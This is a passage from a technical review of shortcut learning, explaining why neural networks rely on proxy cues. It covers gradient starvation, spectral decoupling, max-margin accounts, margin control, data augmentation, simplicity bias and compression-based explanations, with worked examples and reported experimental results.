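The proxy also slows the learning of the intended cue. With very small steps, the margin m grows as dm/dt = c/(1 + e^m), where c is 17 if both cues are present and 1 if the intended cue is alone. At t = 100, the intended cue's weight is 4.6 if it is alone but only 0.44 if the proxy is also present, although the margin is larger with both cues (7.4). The intended cue is equally predictive in both cases, but the proxy raises the margin quickly, and a larger margin slows further learning.

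### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Its theorems concern a network with one hidden layer trained on two classes, each a single vector repeated many times. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the vector's length and the class's share of the data. If the two vectors have equal length and one class makes up 90% of the data, the network needs about nine times as much time to learn the other. This result compares two classes, not two cues within one example.

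*Gradient Starvation* formally defines the effect for cues that share examples. It builds the definition in three steps, treating the network's output as linear in its weights.

1. For each training example, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights at the start of training, and multiply it by the label. These vectors are the rows of a matrix.
2. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition into U·S·Vᵀ. Each column of V is a direction in the space of weights, and the paper calls these directions features. The number s_j in the diagonal matrix S is the strength of feature j, and the entry U_ij is the amount of feature j in example i, with a minus sign if it counts against the label.
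3. Define the network's response to feature j as z_j = Σ_i U_ij·m_i, the sum of the examples' margins weighted by how much of the feature each contains.

The loss includes a penalty (λ/2)·‖θ‖² on the weights θ, so that training has a definite end point, and z_j* is the response there. Feature i *starves* feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the final response to feature j.

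Theorem 2 of the paper shows that the stronger of two features slows the learning of the other when the examples mix them by a small amount δ. At δ = 0, each example contains only one feature, and the network learns the two independently. It also learns them independently if they are equally strong. The proof relies on an approximation that holds only for small δ.

The paper illustrates the theorem with two training examples. Multiplied by their labels, they are (0.8·s₁, −1.2) and (0.6·s₁, 1.6), where the first number is the amount of feature 1 and the second is the amount of feature 2, whose strength is fixed at 2. Feature 1 helps to classify both examples, while feature 2 helps with the second but points to the wrong label for the first. With λ = 0.01, raising the strength of feature 1, s₁, from 2 to 6 raises the final response to feature 1 from 6.3 to 9.0 and lowers the response to feature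 2 from 0.90 to 0.62.

These features differ from cues. In the classifier with the 4-to-1 proxy, every row of the matrix is (4, 1), so the decomposition finds only one feature, a blend of the two cues. The formal definition therefore doesn't determine which cue a linear model relies on more when the two are completely correlated, even though the weight on the intended cue shrinks for the reason the paper describes.

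An experiment illustrates the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in the plane. If the crescents overlap horizontally, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1 between them, a straight line can separate the classes. The network then relies almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

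If the dominant cue also works on new data, ignoring weaker cues can protect a network from overfitting. *Gradient Starvation* borrows the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess, although the book contains everything it would need. This does no harm until the network has to play without the arrows.

### A penalty on the logits

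The remedy that *Gradient Starvation* proposes, called *spectral decoupling*, follows from the equations for the end of training. Let α_i = 1/(1 + e^(m_i)) be the strength with which example i still pulls on its score. With the ordinary penalty on the weights, the final margins satisfy

m_i = (1/λ)·Σ_k K_ik·α_k, where K = U·S²·Uᵀ.

The number K_ik measures the overlap between examples i and k. When it is positive, learning example k also raises the margin of example i. Example i then has less influence on training, which weakens the signal for any other feature it contains. Strong features make these overlaps large because K contains the squared strengths S².

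To cancel S², the method replaces ‖θ‖² with ‖S·Vᵀ·θ‖², which penalizes each direction in proportion to its squared strength. In the linearized network this is simply the sum of the squared logits. The new loss is therefore

Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2)·Σ_i m_i²,

and the condition for its minimum is m_i = α_i/λ. No other example appears in the equation. All training examples end with the same margin, which is 3.36 for λ = 0.01, and in the two-example problem the response to feature 2 stays at 0.67 however strong feature 1 becomes.

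The cancellation works only if the network can set the score of every training example independently, which requires at least as many weights as examples. It also does not fix the reliance on the proxy in the classifier with the 4-to-1 proxy, because any loss that depends only on the scores moves that classifier's weights along (4, 1). The penalty limits how confident the classifier becomes but leaves the proxy with 16/17 of the score. As with Midpoint Mixup, equal margins favor balanced use of two cues only if the cues' proportions vary between examples.

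The penalty had large effects on real images. One test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the label depends on whether the digit is below 5. The colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

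The penalized network had still learned the colour. On images with colour but no digit, both networks answered according to the colour and scored 9.4%. Only the ordinary network had high confidence in its answers, so in the penalized network the shape of a digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

This result does not show that the penalty would work on a proxy nobody knows about, because the experimenters chose the penalty's strength and starting step using accuracy on the test distribution. The wrong labels also made colour the more reliable cue in training, so the penalty lowered accuracy on the training data from 91.1% to 70.0%.

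On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on them from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This variant of the penalty had four settings, chosen for the best accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, a method that uses the group label of every training image, reached 87.8% on that group.

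### Why exceptions do not correct the model

Starvation explains why a network learns little from examples that the proxy already classifies correctly, but it does not by itself explain what happens to the exceptions, the training examples on which the proxy is wrong. The proxy gives the exceptions negative margins, so they produce larger gradients than any other examples, and those gradients favor the intended cue. In the two-input classifier, even one exception would eventually correct the fault. The classifier can get both the exception and the ordinary examples right only if w₂ is more than four times w₁, and with further training the proxy's share of the weights would go to zero.

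Puli and colleagues explain why this correction can fail once the input also contains noise. When some linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the weights, but by a known theorem their direction converges to that of the *max-margin* solution. This is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give every example a margin of at least 1. The cues the model relies on therefore depend on which combination reaches that margin with the smallest sum of squared weights.

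Suppose a model receives an intended cue of size 1 that is always right, a proxy of size B that is wrong on k training examples, and d random noise inputs. The model can classify every training example correctly in two simple ways.

- **Intended cue alone.** A weight of 1 on the intended cue gives every example a margin of 1. The sum of squared weights is 1.
- **Proxy and memorized noise.** A weight of 1/B on the proxy gives ordinary examples a margin of 1 and exceptions a margin of −1. Each exception then needs another 2. Its noise vector has a squared length of about d and is nearly at right angles to the others, so adding 2/d times this vector, with the sign of the label, to the noise weights raises that one margin by 2 and hardly affects the rest. The sum of squared weights is about 1/B² + 4k/d.

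With B = 10, d = 300 and k = 10, the second solution has a squared norm of about 0.14, a seventh of the first's. A mixture of the two can have a smaller norm than either. If c is the squared norm of the second solution, the mixture with the smallest norm gets c/(1 + c) of its margin on ordinary examples from the intended cue, here one eighth, and the rest from the proxy. A new exception then has a margin of about −0.75 plus random noise, and the classifier almost always gets it wrong. More training does not help, because training converges to this mixture.

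The proxy dominates the mixture whenever c is below 1. c is lower when the proxy is larger, when there are fewer exceptions, and when the model has more noise inputs it can use to memorize examples. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues gives precise conditions for n training examples. If fewer than a tenth of them are exceptions, d is at least C₁·k·log(3n) and B is above C₂·√(d/k), then with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier relies more on the proxy than on the intended cue and classifies at most half of new exceptions correctly. The failure does not require an oversized model, because it can occur when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

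The constant C₁ in the proof is in the millions, however, so the theorem would need tens of millions of noise inputs for a single exception among 1,000 examples. The accompanying experiment has 300 inputs and about 100 exceptions, far outside that range. The simple estimate gives c = 1.34, which would put the intended cue slightly ahead, but the trained model was right on only about 30% of new exceptions. This discrepancy probably arises because the estimate assumes that the noise vectors don't overlap, while those of 1,000 examples in 298 dimensions overlap a good deal. The experiment shows the same kind of failure as the theorem but does not confirm the theorem's conditions.

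Weight decay, the usual remedy for overfitting, can lower test accuracy here. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small penalty on the squared weights raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below its level with no penalty. Penalizing large weights favors a cue that works with a small weight.

### Margin control

A classifier that uses only the intended cue has the same margin on every example, while one that relies on the proxy tends to have larger margins on ordinary examples than on exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore use losses, which they call *margin control*, that favor equal margins instead of large ones. One of the four losses they test follows ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u and then mirrors it, so that margins of u + 1 and u − 1 give the same loss. Two others, including spectral decoupling, add a penalty that grows with the size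 of the score.

Their Theorem 2 supports the idea in the linear problem. If there are more examples than inputs and all margins are exactly equal, the classifier uses only the intended cue. If it also used the proxy, the noise inputs would have to make up the difference in margin on every example where the proxy is wrong, and there are too few noise inputs to do this exactly for all examples at once. The proof needs at least one such example, because if the proxy were always right, a weight on the proxy alone would also give equal margins, and margin control would not favor the intended cue.

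In the linear experiment, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training was still below 50% after 100,000. Puli and colleagues then tested margin control on three standard datasets, CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic comments, and the label correlates with mentions of particular groups of people. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst, first when the experimenters tuned the method with group labels on the validation data, then when they had only the class labels.

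| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| **Spectral decoupling** | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| **Logarithmic penalty on scores** | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |

Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model and then trains a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. Its tuning depends on group labels, which someone who does not know the proxy can't provide. Without the labels, the method fell below ordinary training on two of the three datasets, while margin control lost less. Each figure is an average over only two runs, though, and ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points between runs.

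Ordinary training reached 72.8% on the worst CelebA group here, compared with 40.4% in *Gradient Starvation*, so much of the apparent benefit of spectral decoupling in the earlier paper may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could shift this accuracy by more than 20 points. The best ordinary run used high values for both, and its best model came early, after 13 passes, when the loss on each group was about 0.4. They suggest that these settings made training too unstable for the margins to grow, which had much the same effect as margin control. This explanation is compatible with the linear experiment, where weight decay did harm, because there it limited the size of the weights and did not make training unstable.

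In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) attribute a similar role to batch size. They treat training examples as players that choose between a core strategy and a shortcut strategy, and conclude that updates computed from the whole training set favor the shortcut while updates from small batches favor the core strategy. But they assume the rule by which examples switch strategies rather than deriving it from gradient descent. As printed, their theorem on whole-set updates also covers cases in which the payoffs favor the core strategy, so it does not prove that these updates favor the shortcut.

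### Where the two explanations differ

Gradient starvation and the preference for large margins overlap. When the cues are completely correlated, both lead to the same ratio of weights. The max-margin solution of the two-input problem has weights of 4/17 and 1/17, and gradient descent keeps that ratio throughout training. The formal definition of starvation also concerns the end point of training, so the two ideas can't simply be divided into a theory of early training and a theory of late training.

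The two papers differ over why the model relies on the proxy. *Gradient Starvation* attributes this to coupling, where learning one feature removes the signal for another. Puli and colleagues attribute it to the proxy solution needing smaller weights to reach the same margins, so the model would still rely on the proxy even if both cues had received plenty of signal during training. Memorization is also essential to their account, because it lets the model reach large margins on the exceptions without the intended cue.

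The linear experiment partly separates the two theories. The starvation theorem assumes that training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. In the experiment, two examples with the same label and the same proxy value have an inner product of about 101 before noise, so the assumption fails badly. The derivation of spectral decoupling also fails here, because 300 weights cannot set 1,000 scores independently. The penalty still gave 100% test accuracy. Theorem 2 can explain this, because the penalty pushes the margins towards equality and only the intended cue can make them equal.

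This is good evidence that decoupling is not the only reason the penalty works. It is weaker evidence about large networks, where both accounts lead to the same remedy, so its success supports both. Their predictions would differ if exceptions were present but the model could not memorize them. The cost argument predicts that the model would eventually learn the intended cue, as the two-input classifier does, while starvation predicts only that it would learn the cue slowly.

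### Changing the strength of cues through the data

Changing the strength of the cues is an alternative to changing the loss. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) interpret data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, as a way to do this. Blurring a photograph of a cow destroys the fine texture of the grass but leaves the animal's outline, so it weakens the proxy relative to the intended cue. If most cows in the data face right, adding mirror images helps in a different way, by making left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones, so that the network has enough examples to learn both.

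Shen and colleagues analyse the second case in a variant of Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view model. Each example contains one of several valid cues, some common and some rare, together with strong random noise. The network can learn to classify an example through its cue or memorize it through its noise, and the faster process wins. Early in training, the time to learn a cue that appears in a share ρ of the n examples is proportional to 1/ρ. The time to memorize an example is proportional to n/σ^q, where σ is the size of the noise and q is the power in the activation function, at least 3. The network therefore learns the cue first if

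n·ρ ≫ σ^q,

or in words, if the number of examples with the cue is well above a threshold set by the noise.

Suppose q = 3 and σ = 5, so the threshold is about 125 if we ignore constants. In 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 cows face right and 50 face left. The network learns to recognize right-facing cows and memorizes the other 50 pictures. Adding a mirror image of every picture gives 1,000 cows facing each way, so both cues are now far above the threshold.

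Theorems 3 and 4 confirm this reasoning for a two-layer network. Without augmentation, the network has learned none of the rare cues when it first classifies every training example correctly, and at that point it misclassifies about half of the new examples that contain them. With augmentation, it learns every cue, and its error becomes negligible as the input dimension grows. The proofs assume that the input dimension is much larger than the square of the number of examples and that the augmentation exchanges the cues perfectly. They also describe the network at only one moment in training, so they do not rule out that it would learn the rare cues later, though Shen and colleagues expect the gradients to stay small once it classifies every example correctly.

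For a proxy such as grass, they only sketch a proof. When a proxy occurs in both classes, the network learns it at a rate that depends on the difference between its frequencies in the two, so grass in 80% of cow pictures and 10% of the others would act like a cue with a frequency of 70%. If that frequency is high enough, the network learns the proxy before it memorizes the exceptions.

They tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They inserted the same row of random pixels into some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test images had no such row. In one version of the training, the row moved up or down by as much as two pixels on each pass, while the rest of the image stayed the same. The rows were originally at heights 9 and 22 of 32, so the moving row always stayed in its original half and was as predictive as before.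 Test accuracy nevertheless improved. The movement had reduced only the proxy's availability, making it harder to learn but no less reliable.

Random cropping, which also moves the row, often helped more, but it shifts the animals too and may improve accuracy for other reasons. Because the test images lacked the row, the experiment measures how much the network had learned about cats and dogs. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if a cat appeared with the row in the dogs' position.

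Another of their experiments suggests that adding data can fail to help even when all of it is correct. Each input had 15 pixels, one of which carried the label while the rest contained noise. Shen and colleagues started with a balanced set, in which the informative pixel was in each position equally often, and added examples in which it was always the third pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, the added examples left test accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

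## Experiments with built-in cues in image and synthetic data

Experimenters can study networks too complicated for the proofs by planting two cues in the training data and seeing which one a network follows when the cues conflict. Early experiments of this kind compared cues that need a simple rule with cues that need a complicated one.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained standard image networks on pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they tested how accurately a linear classifier could read each property from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the harder-to-read property of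 a pair even harder to read, although that property predicted every label.

A network may carry information that it doesn't use, so this is only indirect evidence of reliance. Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly, using inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy cue that a linear rule can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that requires an XOR computation (checking whether binary values differ). The hard cue was right 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's accuracy from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one cue, they made the other uninformative at test time. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was weak, but it relied more on the easy cue when that cue was right 80% of the time, even though the hard cue was right more often.

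Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference for simple cues. They measured a cue's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best possible use of it. With a linear cue, a single threshold separates the two classes. With a *slab* cue, the classes alternate in bands, and five bands need four pieces. They trained networks on data with one linear cue and many five-band cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear cue between test examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the five-band cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

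When images showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, four standard networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

In another test, the linear cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the seven-band cues were always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and about 50% once the experimenters shuffled the linear cue. When the training data lacked the linear cue, the same networks learned the band cues and scored 100%. The networks had therefore relied entirely on the less predictive cue, which lowered their ordinary test accuracy. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not prevent this.

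### Setting predictivity and availability separately

An XOR rule and a linear rule differ in kind, so these experiments don't show how much extra availability it takes to outweigh a given loss of predictivity. Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set availability and predictivity numerically. They generated each example in three steps.

1. Pick the label y, either +1 or −1, with equal probability.
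2. Draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the proxy and z_c for the intended cue, from normal distributions with variance 1 and means y·μ_s and y·μ_c. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation σ, usually 0.6.
3. Multiply each number by an amplification, α_s or α_c, and place it along its own random direction, w_s or w_c, in a space of 100 dimensions. The input is x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c.

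A cue's predictivity is the probability that its hidden number has the same sign as the label, and it depends only on the number's mean. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. Amplification changes the number's size but not its sign, so it changes the cue's availability but not its predictivity. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by *nesting*, or passing a cue through the layers of a random network to make it harder to recover.

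Some reliance on the proxy is optimal here, because both cues carry information. The best classifier gives z_s and z_c weights in the proportion

(μ_s − σ·μ_c) : (μ_c − σ·μ_s).

For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, this is about 0.27 to 0.66. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier, using 900 probe inputs that covered all combinations of the two hidden numbers evenly. Let a_s be the share of probes on which a classifier's answer matches the sign of the proxy, and a_c the share on which it matches the sign of the intended cue. Their measure of reliance is then equivalent to

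reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|,

which is 1 for a classifier that always follows the proxy, −1 for one that always follows the intended cue, and 0 for equal reliance. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

### What increases the bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, and Hermann and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied too much on the larger one. When the proxy was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the intended cue, even if it was less predictive. To compare networks of different shapes, Hermann and colleagues used one such setting, in which the proxy had a predictivity of 0.85 and the intended cue 0.9, but the proxy was 64 times as large.

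A model can have a positive bias and still follow the proxy on fewer than half of the probes where the cues conflict. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier follows the proxy on about 16% of these probes, which gives it a reliance of −0.67. Hermann and colleagues plot one trained network with a bias of 0.53. At these predictivities, a network with that bias would follow the proxy on about 43% of the conflict probes, far more than is optimal. Shah and colleagues' experiment with a noisy linear cue is a clearer case of a model relying entirely on a less predictive cue.

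Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. With equally predictive cues and a proxy 32 times as large, networks with ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) had a larger bias than networks of the same shape with linear units. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce this effect. When the two cues were amplified equally, the networks also relied too much on the less deeply nested one.

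Hermann and colleagues then used the hidden numbers to generate images. The proxy set the colour of a circle and the intended cue set the colour of a square, and both shapes appeared at random positions without overlapping. ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as they enlarged it, up to five times the area of the square. At four times the area, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive than the square. This suggests one reason why networks often rely on the background in photographs of animals, since it usually covers more of the image than the animal does.

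They tested that idea on the Waterbirds photographs, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background's predictivity rose, accuracy on conflict images fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or turning it grey improved accuracy on these images. Adding noise to the background or filtering out its fine detail also increased reliance on the bird. Since the background remained just as predictive, these changes must have worked through availability. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, responded to the same changes when the experimenters trained only its last layer on the birds.

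### Why linear models looked nearly unbiased

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, even with large amplification, whereas the linear classifier with the 4-to-1 proxy followed the larger cue on every conflict example. The results differ because only one of the datasets determines how a model should weight the cues.

In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two classes overlap. Some examples have misleading values of both hidden numbers, so no weighting classifies every example correctly, and a single weighting is best. A linear model's score is β_s·z_s + β_c·z_c, where each β is the amplification times the model's learned weight. If the experimenters multiply the proxy by 64, the model can divide the proxy's weight by 64 and give every input the same score as before. The best values of β therefore don't depend on amplification, and gradient descent reaches them if it runs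 long enough.

Amplification does affect the speed of learning. Gradient descent changes each β at a rate proportional to the square of its amplification, so the β of a proxy 64 times as large initially changes 64² = 4,096 times as fast. If training stops too early, a linear model can still rely too much on the proxy.

When the classes are perfectly separable, training with cross-entropy approaches the max-margin solution, so the sizes of the cues partly determine which one the model relies on.

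Hermann and colleagues also used a different loss, the squared error. On an example with margin m, it equals (1 − m)², so it is lowest at a margin of 1 and has a minimum even for separable classes. But if the two cues are perfectly correlated, this loss does not determine their weights either. In the 4-to-1 example, any weights that satisfy 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 make the loss zero, and gradient descent from zero weights ends at 4/17 and 1/17, the same ratio as with cross-entropy. Unlike the model that Puli and colleagues trained, these linear models could not use noise to memorize exceptions, because their 100-dimensional inputs varied in only two directions.

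A ReLU network can also learn an optimal linear rule, so the overlap of the classes does not explain why ReLU networks are biased. Hermann and colleagues address this bias with a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network is approximately *kernel regression*, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They assume that the examples of each class lie close together and examine how the learned function changes when they rescale either cue. They consider a model unbiased if it is equally sensitive to both changes.

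By this measure, linear networks are always unbiased. For ReLU networks, the first eight derivatives of the sensitivity measure are the same for both cues, and the ninth differs by a positive factor times

α_s²·μ_s² − α_c²·μ_c².

A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and mean. If the cues are equally predictive, that is always the more available cue. If the proxy has a predictivity of 0.85 and the other cue 0.9, the network favors the proxy once its amplification is only about 1.24 times the other cue's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel.

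The theorem for linear networks does not explain why the linear models in the experiments were nearly unbiased, which was due to the overlap between the classes. In the theorem, the classes are so tightly clustered that the cues are almost completely correlated, which leaves the linear kernel with only one function. Rescaling a cue changes that function's overall size but not its shape, so the measure detects no bias. But the function weights each hidden number by α²·μ, so when the cues are equally predictive, a proxy four times as large still contributes 16 times as much to the score, as in the 4-to-1 example.

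### Changing which cues count as simple

Amplification makes a cue larger without making the rule for using it simpler, so a preference for simple functions can't fully explain the results of Hermann and colleagues. This preference remains a plausible explanation for the experiments with XOR and slab cues. Much of it comes from the network's design, although researchers often attribute it to gradient descent.

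Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights, computed the network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting function in three ways. The first was the average frequency of the waves that add up to the function, so a function that fluctuates more rapidly counts as more complex. The second was based on the order of the polynomials needed to represent the function, and the third on how well a compression program could shorten the list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

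Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's internal values, removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do in language models, raised complexity. Network width made no difference. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also tended to produce repetitive, compressible sequences, and changing its activation function changed how repetitive they were.

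Teney and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the functions a network tends to compute affects which cue it relies on. They placed a band of colour beside images of handwritten digits and trained networks to output a number proportional to the digit. The brightness of the band gave the same number in all but about 3% of the training images. To shift the complexity of the functions each network tended to compute, they put a constant multiplier in front of each activation function. With small multipliers, tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the colour. Performance on the digit was best at an intermediate multiplier and fell at larger ones. The training data stayed the same, so the change in which cue the network learned came from its design.

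In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function itself. They represented it as a chain of short line segments, usually with about 50 adjustable points, and trained it in two nested loops.

1. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights while the activation function stays fixed.
2. The outer loop measures that network's loss on separate validation data and adjusts the activation function to lower it.

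Teney and colleagues applied the method to collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, with ten classes of each. In the training collages, both halves indicated the label. A ReLU network relied on the digits and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. They then learned one activation function using validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, and another using collages in which only the digit did. Networks trained from scratch on the same ambiguous collages relied more on the photograph with the first function and more on the digit with the second.

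The validation collages provided the information about which cue to use. The method needs data that separate the two cues, so it doesn't help someone who has only examples in which the cues are completely correlated. The shift was also incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs whose labels could not be predicted from the digits, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. A suitable activation function can make the complex cue easier to learn, but the network may still end up relying on the simpler one.

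### When a complex cue is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and predictivity in one quantity, measured in bits. Imagine sending the labels of a data set to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model, then uses the model's predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin-flip prediction costs one bit. For N examples, the expected total is

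total cost = L + N·D,

where L is the length of the model's description and D is the average number of bits needed per label. (Marty and colleagues subtract the part of D that no model could avoid, which is the same for every model and doesn't affect the comparison.) Their hypothesis is that a trained network relies on the cue whose model has the lowest total cost.

A complex cue adds to L and can reduce D. The description is a one-off cost, while the saving grows with every example, so the complex cue becomes the better choice at

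N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose a model based on the cow's shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on grass, but encodes each photograph's label in 0.1 fewer bits. With 5,000 photographs, the shape model saves only 500 bits on labels, so the grass model has the shorter total description. The totals are equal at 10,000 photographs, and at 20,000 the shape model's total is 1,000 bits shorter.

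A perfect cue saves about 0.1 bit compared with a proxy that is right 98.7% of the time. The table keeps the number of extra bits at 1,000 and varies how often the proxy is right.

| Predictivity of the proxy | Bits saved per example by a perfect cue | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.469 | about 2,100 |
| **98.7%** | 0.100 | about 10,000 |
| **99.9%** | 0.011 | about 88,000 |
| **100%** | 0 | no number is enough |

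In the last row, the correlation is complete, so using the shape saves no bits on any photograph. The model based on the ground still needs 1,000 fewer bits, however many such photographs there are.

To test the hypothesis, Marty and colleagues measured the description length of a neural network. They trained networks on data sets of increasing size in which only one cue was informative. At each size, they recorded how many more bits a new label took to encode than it would take with the final network, and they added up these excess bits. A cue is simple by this measure if a network needs few examples to learn it. Description length is therefore close to availability, and it depends on the network and the training method as well as on the cue.

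In their benchmark, a model must classify whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In one version, the digit always gives the right label, while its colour matches the label in 75% of the images. Small networks with two hidden layers relied on the colour when the training set was small and switched to the digit as it grew. When the colour was less predictive, they switched at a smaller training set size, as the formula predicts.

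In another version, more data led the network away from the intended cue. Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels wrong, so a model that relied on the digit could reach at most 85% accuracy. The images came from two equally common environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone did not predict the label. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and recover every label, including the wrong ones. The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but on the patterns and colour when trained on more. This switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorize. A network that relies on the patterns may fail in a new environment, so a smaller training set would have been safer.

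Across all the configurations Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory within this benchmark, but the predictions were not independent of the networks, because the team estimated the costs by training the same kind of network on each cue separately. The result therefore shows that how fast and how well a network learns each cue alone can predict which one it will rely on when both are present, but not how to tell in advance which cues will be simple for a network. The theory also predicts sudden switches between cues, but the real networks switched gradually and used both for a time.

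The account can make sense of the earlier contests between cues. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, a cue that is right 90% of the time saves about 0.25 bits per label compared with one that is right 80% of the time, or about 65 bits over the 256 training examples. The hard cue would therefore be worth using only if learning it took fewer bits than that.

The noisy linear cue of Shah and colleagues gave no information on one example in ten, so a perfect cue would save an average of 0.1 bit per label. If a network guesses on the first M examples before it learns the seven-band cues, describing those cues takes roughly M bits, and using them shortens the total description only after about 10·M examples. So a data set can be large enough for a network to learn a complex cue when it is the only cue, but too small for the network to use it when a simple cue that is almost as good is also available.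 If this explanation is right, enough extra data would have made the networks switch to the seven-band cues.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce the amount of data needed, because a network that has already learned something about shapes has less left to learn about cows. This could lower the crossover point, but if the cues were completely correlated, there would still be no crossover as long as the proxy remained easier to learn. If pretraining made the intended cue easier to learn than the proxy, the network would rely on that cue from the start.

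*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that predictive models withstand shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones, which seems at first to favour reliance on simple cues. The paper calls one feature simpler than another if models make smaller errors on a task involving it when tested on new data from the training distribution. In a test on photographs of faces, baldness was the simple feature and big lips the complex one, and the model withstood shifts in baldness better.

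This is compatible with the failures of networks that rely on simple proxies, because a feature can become more or less common without changing how it relates to the label. A model that recognizes baldness accurately can still do so when more people in the photographs are bald. But if baldness no longer matched the label, a model that relied on it would fail no matter how well it recognized bald people.

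## Experiments with competing cues in language models

The Redwood Research project *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026) tested pairs of competing text properties. A classifier trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose sorted the two combinations missing from its training data by language, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code and English code with English prose.

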